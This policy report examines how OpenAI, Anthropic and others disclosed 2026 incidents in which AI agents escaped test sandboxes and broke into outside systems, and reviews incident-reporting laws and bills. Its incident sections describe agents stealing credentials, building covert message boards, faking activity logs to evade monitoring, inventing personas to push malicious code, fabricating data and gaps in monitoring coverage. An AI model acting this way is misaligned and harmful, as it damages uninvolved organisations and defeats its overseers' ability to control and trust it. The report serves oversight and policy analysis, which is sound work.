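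Some of the most useful sharing may produce no written report, so counts of reports would miss it. Many PSOs hold *safe tables*, confidential meetings where staff from different hospitals describe errors and discuss how to prevent them. One PSO said its membership had quadrupled since it began holding them. It said its members hesitated to submit written reports of harm, but "they will talk in a protected environment". A hospital that attends can learn from another's mistake the same day, but the information does not reach AHRQ, the national database or hospitals that did not attend.

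## What AI developers disclosed about their incidents in 2026

Laws protect the information that hospitals share about medical errors and companies share about cyber threats, but AI developers had no comparable protection in 2026. When their systems broke into other organisations' computers, the developers largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when. CNA explained in September that no general US rule requires them to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

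The incidents involved *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by running programs and using websites. Developers train and test agents before release, often in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, repeatedly reached the systems of people who had nothing to do with the tests. The table lists the main cases by date.

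| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When it told the victim | When the public learned | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model broke into outside systems | January | Anthropic | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Gathering records for an outside review |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
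| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | 24 May to 22 June | The wiki's moderator | Unclear | Unclear | 4 September, from Reuters | A press report |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | Unclear | 10 September | After 10 September | Probably OpenAI's review of its logs |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement and an alert inside OpenAI |

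In the two cases disclosed in July, the developers told the victims within three days of learning what had happened, and the public within six. Most of the delay came earlier, when the developers either had not looked or had not understood what they saw.

Meta and Google have also acknowledged similar incidents, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*.

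### Hugging Face and the warnings before it

During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents escaped their sandbox through a software flaw, found other people's login credentials online and used them to reach Hugging Face's internal systems and copy private data. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites an outside investigation that found about 1,200 agents sharing a message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

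Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal systems. The next day the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this discovery that it was responsible.

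OpenAI published its first statement a day later. It had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI. The disclosure therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have disclosed a break-in that the victim had missed.

OpenAI had received several warnings before the attack:

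- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The agents had built the board inside Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to probe the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
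- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. If so, disclosure first failed inside the company, between the people who saw the behaviour and those who could have stopped the tests.

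OpenAI did promptly report the flaw in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting software flaws, but OpenAI was still working on one for reporting the behaviour of agents two months later, when it told Reuters that it would share a framework "soon", according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*.

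OpenAI disclosed the incident in stages over five weeks. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement under the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". It first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August, OpenAI released its technical report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the missed warnings.

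The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The three warnings listed above all came before 7 July, so the best outside investigation of the incident did not cover how OpenAI had handled them. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers.

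METR (2026) disclosed the limits of its work. Its investigators spent six days on site, and OpenAI could redact the report. After further feedback from the company, they changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims. Even so, they had access to evidence that no outsider could have obtained without OpenAI's cooperation, and they thought it very valuable to bring in independent researchers this early.

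### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first statement. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified three incidents the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs led to break-ins at three organisations.

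In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. In one case, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

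The two victims that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed the break-ins. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not publicly name any of the three victims. Anthropic could probably have repaired its tests and told nobody, and there was a fair chance that the break-ins would have stayed hidden. Under the first section's condition for disclosure, a firm in this position would stay silent unless the collateral cost is low or the firm values its reputation for honesty.

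OpenAI's disclosure may have made it less damaging for Anthropic to disclose its own incidents. Anthropic could present them beside a larger one, and it pointed out that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out and that it had found the incidents itself. OpenAI's disclosure had also made it more likely that somebody else would start looking for such incidents. This doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have kept quiet, but it would be wrong to treat its disclosure as wholly unprompted.

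#### How the first account changed

In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic staff found another set of test runs with internet access that the company's first search had missed. One of them, from January, contained a fourth break-in, which the company disclosed on 9 September. Preparing for an outside review therefore helped bring a serious incident to light before the reviewers had started work.

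Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly with the test set-up rather than Claude's behaviour. It based this partly on Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards an answer that let Claude continue, and that the models had been reckless. When researchers replayed the most worrying case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

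The September assessment also made one of the original incidents look worse. The July post said that Claude had taken credentials from the company with the same name as the target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. The assessment added that Claude had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic says it had to rely on a preliminary analysis because it wanted to disclose quickly. That seems reasonable, since the victims needed to know. But anyone who read only the July post would have gotten the wrong explanation of the incidents and an incomplete count. The European aviation rules address this problem with staged deadlines.

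### What outsiders found on public websites

OpenAI's agents also left messages on public websites. From late May they used DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki, to exchange answers to a timed test. Their environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. In Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June. The agents kept posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

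The first news report came three months after the moderator's discovery. Researchers spotted the activity in August and took their findings to Reuters, which published the story on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI first said it could not respond to a report it had not been able to review. OpenAI had confirmed the activity by 7 September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had gone weeks without disclosing it.

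The wiki's moderator knew that something strange was happening but could not easily tell whose agents were responsible, and Hugging Face had the same difficulty. An inspector who finds a leak at a factory knows whose factory it is, but someone who discovers an incident involving agents also has to work out which company the agents belong to. The best evidence is usually in the developer's own logs.

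Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described how volunteers began finding more sites within hours of the wiki story's publication. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026), six independent investigations had together found more than ten undisclosed sites. One researcher said he had identified 18. A separate Fortune article (2026) reported that agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher.

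Most of this was closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI told Reuters that its own review had so far "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That may well be accurate, but it does not rule out smaller incidents that were still serious.

On 18 June, an OpenAI model in training was researching public information on medicines when it gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, on 10 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. Officials said the portal held no individual medical records and that the main Medicare systems were safe.

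How bad the 12-week delay was depends on when OpenAI found out about the incident. Staff reported it promptly if they first came across it in the logs on 8 September, but if they knew in June, they withheld it from a government for most of the summer. OpenAI most likely found it while reviewing its agents' activity, since that review was already under way when the notice came, six days after the wiki story.

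### Two records that developers did not control

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident, during a hacking exercise with seven models. Staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving one of the test machines, and staff shut down every run within about an hour.

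AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

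These figures are valuable because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. They put the rate at 8% of runs, compared with six in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) in Anthropic's first review. The gap is weak evidence about honesty. AISI gave every agent an open connection and a very hard task, and errors in some of its instructions implied that there was no solution within the rules. Most of Anthropic's runs probably gave the agent neither the opportunity nor a reason to break the rules. AISI also warns that the 19 actions it reported were not separate incidents, since most came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

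AISI's rate is still useful for judging the developers' disclosures. It suggests that a model with internet access and a difficult task may misbehave often enough that a developer running thousands of such tests should expect incidents, so a developer that reports none needs to explain how it searched for them.

AISI's account is not fully neutral, because the institute ran the tests and had to explain its own mistakes. Its general security monitoring took three days to catch the activity, and it is now checking past tests for incidents it missed. On the day AISI published, a second outside tester also reported incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

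The other independent record came from Transluce, a laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI systems. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, its researchers Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined a security service that visits web addresses on request and publishes the results. Agents had been using the service to reach parts of the internet that their own restrictions blocked. The researchers collected about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, and found that the activity had begun by 6 March 2026, and possibly as early as November 2025.

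The March date is two months before the earliest event in OpenAI's technical report but later than Anthropic's January break-in. Transluce's firmer evidence therefore extends the record further back for OpenAI's agents more than for the whole industry. Even the extension for OpenAI is uncertain, because the researchers linked only some of the activity to agents already attributed to OpenAI.

They also found three failed attempts to hack providers of public data: a university library in New Mexico, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents were doing ordinary research and tried to get around the sites' defences after normal requests failed. The problem is therefore broader than it appeared from the July disclosures, which concerned models that had been told to hack something.

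A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported two more failed hacking attempts, against a US Department of Education database and Canada's national archive, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. Agents had also probed many other US government sites using aggressive methods that fell short of hacking. The researchers had so far found no case in these data of an agent obtaining non-public information.

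Transluce's researchers can see only what agents did through a few public services, and they often can't tell who was operating the agents. A developer can see far more in its own review but chooses what to publish. The Medicare access shows why both methods are needed. A search of public traces found agents on one Australian health site, and OpenAI reported the access to another.

Independent reports continued in October. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's report of 14 October that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get past website restrictions during runs of public benchmarks. No attempt is known to have succeeded. Anyone can run a public benchmark, so the models' developers may not have been running the agents. Another report from the same day involved an unidentified model and operator.

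### Why the total is unknown

Developers do not monitor everything their agents do. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two cases the company reported. At that rate, even a monitor that never made a mistake would miss about 80 of 100 break-ins spread evenly over the runs. Sampling works better for behaviour that keeps recurring. In one of the two cases, models were writing themselves instructions to hide mistakes, and the monitor caught this after six weeks.

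Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents it had already found. Those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But the monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried Anthropic most, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led them to classify its actions as harmless.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is fairly good evidence that the searched records contain few other break-ins of this kind. The evidence would be stronger if something other than Claude had reviewed the records, and it does not cover internal use that Anthropic does not monitor.

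OpenAI is much further from a complete count. It has said it has petabytes of agent logs to review and is notifying dozens of third parties, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by DT Next expected the review and notifications "to take months". The company is starting with the most serious incidents, so the ones it reviews later should be milder if it sorts them correctly.

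Victims can't supply the missing information either. The victims of Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing, and even Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that a later analysis recovered. When a developer has published no review, outsiders can't tell whether its agents behaved well or nobody checked. The EPA had the same difficulty with firms that reported nothing.

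### Which disclosures were voluntary, and what followed

The disclosures varied in how voluntary they were. Reuters and the researchers forced OpenAI to confirm the wiki activity. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on its own initiative, but only after the victim had gone public. A competitor's statement prompted Anthropic to disclose incidents that the victims had not noticed. It is hard to tell how voluntary the Medicare notice was without knowing what led to it.

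Developers have also reported smaller cases that outsiders had little chance of finding. OpenAI described a model in training that logged in to a data service with someone's leaked key, failed to get the figures it wanted and invented nine values. Anthropic reported that an employee's agent had started other agents, one of which deleted other jobs, probably by accident. These reports are useful for studying how agents fail, but disclosing them did the companies little harm. In that respect they resemble firms' ready disclosures of missing forms to the EPA, although a report that an agent invented data is much more informative than a report that a chemical inventory was late.

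The clearest benefit of disclosure was that it led another company to check for incidents of its own. OpenAI's statement of 21 July prompted the review in which Anthropic found its three break-ins, and Anthropic then urged other laboratories to search their records. The victims could then secure their systems. None of this would have happened if OpenAI had fixed its problem quietly. The firms had made similar mistakes, such as trusting a sandbox that nobody had checked thoroughly, so a warning from one was useful to the others.

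Disclosure also brought official attention. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, and the Australian government began investigating the Medicare incident. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. News reports said the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it, though it may have given the agency more to ask about.

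The FTC can act against companies that mislead the public about their products' safety, including by concealing known weaknesses, as CNA explains. A developer that discloses an incident may therefore give the agency evidence that its earlier assurances were wrong. But hiding an incident risks a more serious case if a researcher or an employee reveals it.

The lessons for the next firm could depend on where the evidence is. If its agents have left traces on public websites, it should expect volunteers to find them and would do better to disclose the incident first. OpenAI's experience with the wiki supports that. But if the only evidence is in its own logs, the firm may notice that Anthropic, which searched its records and told its victims, came under the same federal investigation as OpenAI.

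A developer may also notice how much work a search of its logs creates. OpenAI has dozens of third parties to notify because it kept its logs and is reading them. A developer that deleted its logs after a week would have far fewer incidents to report.

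## AI incident reporting in law and in proposed law

In 2026, an AI developer had to report an incident to a government only if the incident met a legal definition, and California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's definition. Most AI incident-reporting laws and bills require developers to report and offer them little in return beyond confidentiality. One bill drafted in the US House of Representatives would also limit how courts and regulators may use the reports. Other measures protect developers that test their systems or publish safety documents, even if they report nothing.

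### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must report any *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

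Any of the following is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

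A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

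Only the clause on deception applies before anyone is hurt or anything is destroyed. If a thief copied a company's most advanced model, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft until it led to an injury or a catastrophe. This narrowness seems deliberate, because the Act's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which includes theft of weights leading to property damage.

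Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the Act sets no penalty for them. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach of these duties. The Act gives private parties no right to do so (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

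The Act keeps developers' reports confidential by exempting them from the public-records law, and the annual summary that the office must produce from January 2027 will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. But the Act gives developers neither disclosure immunity nor a privilege. Officials may pass a report to the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and nothing in the Act stops the Attorney General from using it to build a case.

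SB 53 also protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the Act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that it is too hard to prove that a danger meets the threshold for catastrophic risk, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who saw AI agents breaking into one small company would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

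### Why the 2026 incidents fell outside the definition

At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems or the activity on the German wiki either.

This is clearly right for most of the definition. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception is less clear. According to METR's investigation, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. They did so during a test, but OpenAI designed it to measure hacking, so the exemption for tests that elicit deception may not apply. The state could still argue that an attack on one company doesn't demonstrate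 a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published, so he may not have considered this evidence.

A spokesperson for his office later defended the result, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues more broadly for a limited law, saying that California should concentrate on demonstrated risks, collect information and refine the rules later. A wide duty could also produce more reports than the office receiving them can handle, as happened to the EPA when it fell behind on its chemical-risk submissions.

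But the break-ins of 2026 were demonstrated risks, and California had no right to a report on them. The gap fits poorly with the law's main purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. The report concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

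A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From January 2027, the Act requires an annual review of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to revisit that themselves.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and a California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have mattered more than a wider definition of an incident, because the 15-day reporting period begins only when a developer discovers the incident. Anthropic found its January break-in only in August, while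 preparing for an outside review.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary could mention that agents keep escaping from their sandbox, but the developer decides what to assess. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the Act.

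Having no duty to report did not spare OpenAI an inquiry. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original Act set its threshold for serious harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with 50 in California's SB 53, and gave developers 72 hours to report, according to the CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the Act largely into line with SB 53 but kept a shorter reporting deadline, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Reports will go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

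Illinois has followed with SB 315, which its emergency management agency and Attorney General administer together. KPMG's *State AI safety laws* summarises the definition of a critical safety incident as including unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls. New York and Illinois have therefore both copied most of the definition that excluded the Hugging Face attack. If an identical attack happened in 2027, New York's shorter deadline would make no difference unless officials there read the deception clause more broadly.

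The EU's AI Act has a duty of its own for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c) requires their providers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
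- serious harm to property or the environment.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Unlike California's, the European definition does not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so more incidents should qualify. But it is unclear whether a break-in that only copies data causes "serious harm to property". According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian Medicare portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers. It wants regulators to interpret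 the duty in light of its purpose and to give developers stronger incentives to report incidents voluntarily.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face. The bill would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the US Department of Commerce within 72 hours. An earlier draft allowed 15 days.

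The bill defines a critical safety incident far more broadly than California does. Even if nobody was hurt, the definition would cover unauthorised access to model weights, a developer's loss of control over a model, and a model's deception of its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception. An agent that escapes from its sandbox has arguably escaped its developer's control, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified within days of discovery. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a developer might argue that it still had control because it could have shut the agents down at any time.

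The reports could contain little detail. A developer would have to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and later regulations would set any further details. Commerce would have no power to demand documents, so it would depend on what the developer chose to add. Employees could use the same confidential channel, but the bill doesn't protect them from dismissal if they do.

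Outside reviewers would provide a partial check. The largest developers, only about five companies, would have to hire licensed "independent verification organizations", which would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the government. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend a model's development or use, a power that BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lists. Like the FAA inspector on an airline's event review committee, the reviewers would be outsiders who could pass on bad news.

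The bill has made little progress. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan's version would widen incident reporting further and override only less strict state laws, whereas the original would replace the reporting duties of California, New York and Illinois.

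Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then, and the new majorities may write different terms.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI changed its position on reporting after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In June, it had published a blueprint for federal law, in which it proposed a duty to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". The attack happened in a test, so such a law might not have covered it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews the blueprint clause by clause.

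In August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including clear incident reporting, monitoring for misaligned behaviour and prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls.

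The request for monitoring may be the most useful of these. A duty to report known problems does little if a company doesn't look for them, and can discourage it from looking. OpenAI's monitors covered only a fifth of the samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. If the law required developers to monitor their agents, they could no longer avoid the reporting duty by staying ignorant.

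The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* is more sceptical, observing that a large laboratory already does everything on the list, while a smaller competitor would have to build a department to comply. Burdening competitors may be part of OpenAI's motive, but this isn't a strong objection to reporting, since writing to a regulator after a break-in costs little compared with training a frontier model. The article also reports that OpenAI supported four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots, and that Newsom had just signed two of them.

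Khan argues that the hard part of incident reporting is defining which incidents count, and the June blueprint leaves that open. Her example is a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. She also argues that a reporting duty needs a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality, none of which the blueprint supplies. A reporting duty also works only if the developer can see what its model is doing. After a company releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't observe most of the incidents that follow.

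Anthropic has drafted a bill, which its representatives showed to members of Congress in October. It would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and would protect whistleblowers, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Evaluators registered with Commerce would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay these evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result.

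The proposal remains a private draft. Under it, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency could suspend a model, and the draft would override some state laws, including California's. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

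### Moran's bill and the limits on using reports

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has drafted a bill that combines a heavy penalty for failing to report with protection for those who report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give a developer seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce once it knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity has occurred. The 23 June text has no bill number. Moran has since become a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus plans to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

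The bill would cover much more than accidents. A developer would have to report:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- theft of model weights, and attempts at theft that had a credible chance of success;
- capabilities that could seriously help someone carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones;
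- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research in ways that could threaten national security or public safety;
- near misses, where a serious incident was likely and only luck or an outsider prevented it.

The last category would apply if an agent slipped malicious code into software that hospitals use, and a volunteer happened to notice it before anyone installed the update. SB 53 would not require the agent's developer to report this.

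Developers wouldn't have to report behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, provided the test alone caused it, the model wasn't in production use, and the behaviour didn't indicate how the model would act once deployed. A hacking test is designed to elicit attacks on a fictional target, not on real companies, so the break-ins of 2026 would probably have been reportable.

The table compares the main reporting duties.

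| | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline | Who receives the report | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for imminent danger | Yes, except for some deception by models |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Shorter than California's (72 hours in the original bill) | Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California |
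| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code of practice) | AI Office | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee; under revision | 72 hours | Department of Commerce | No, for theft of weights, deception or loss of control |
| Moran's bill | Draft of June 2026 | 7 days | Department of Commerce | No |

#### The penalty for silence

Moran's bill sets a penalty of up to $2 million for each violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. The condition for disclosure in the first section shows the effect of these penalties, with *F* as the penalty for failing to report. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $3 million in lawsuits and lost customers once it became known, and preparing a report costs $50,000. Under SB 53, with its maximum penalty of $1 million, the developer would expect to save money by reporting only if it thought the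 chance of being found out was above about 76%. Under Moran's bill, the penalty could reach $60 million if the incident became known 30 days after the deadline, which would lower that threshold to about 5%.

These are maximum penalties. Commerce would have to consider the developer's good faith, its record and how serious the violation was, so actual penalties would probably be lower. The calculation also doesn't cover a developer that never examined its logs and so never formed a "reasonable belief" that anything had happened.

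#### What a report could not be used for

Under Moran's bill, nobody could use the developer's report as evidence, or obtain it through discovery, in any civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer. The same would apply to material written for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. No federal, state or local government could use the submitted information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer. Public-records laws would not apply to the information, and the developer would keep any trade-secret protection or legal privilege it already had.

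Despite this protection, the bill would let the government use a report to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, and to punish a developer that broke the reporting rules. The developer would also remain liable for the incident itself if information obtained independently of the report was enough to establish liability.

This is closer to an audit privilege than to disclosure immunity, because reporting would not cancel any penalty for the incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital supplier's network, and the agent's developer reports the break-in on time. The supplier couldn't get the report, but it could sue and demand the developer's server logs, which predate the report. A state attorney general could investigate in the same way.

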